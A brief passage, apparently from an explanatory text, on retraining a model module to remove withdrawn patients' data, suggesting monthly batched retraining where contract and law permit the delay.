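Retraining the module takes at most a tenth as many steps as the original run. If several patients withdraw, the developer could retrain once a month and remove their data together, provided the contract and the law allow the delay.
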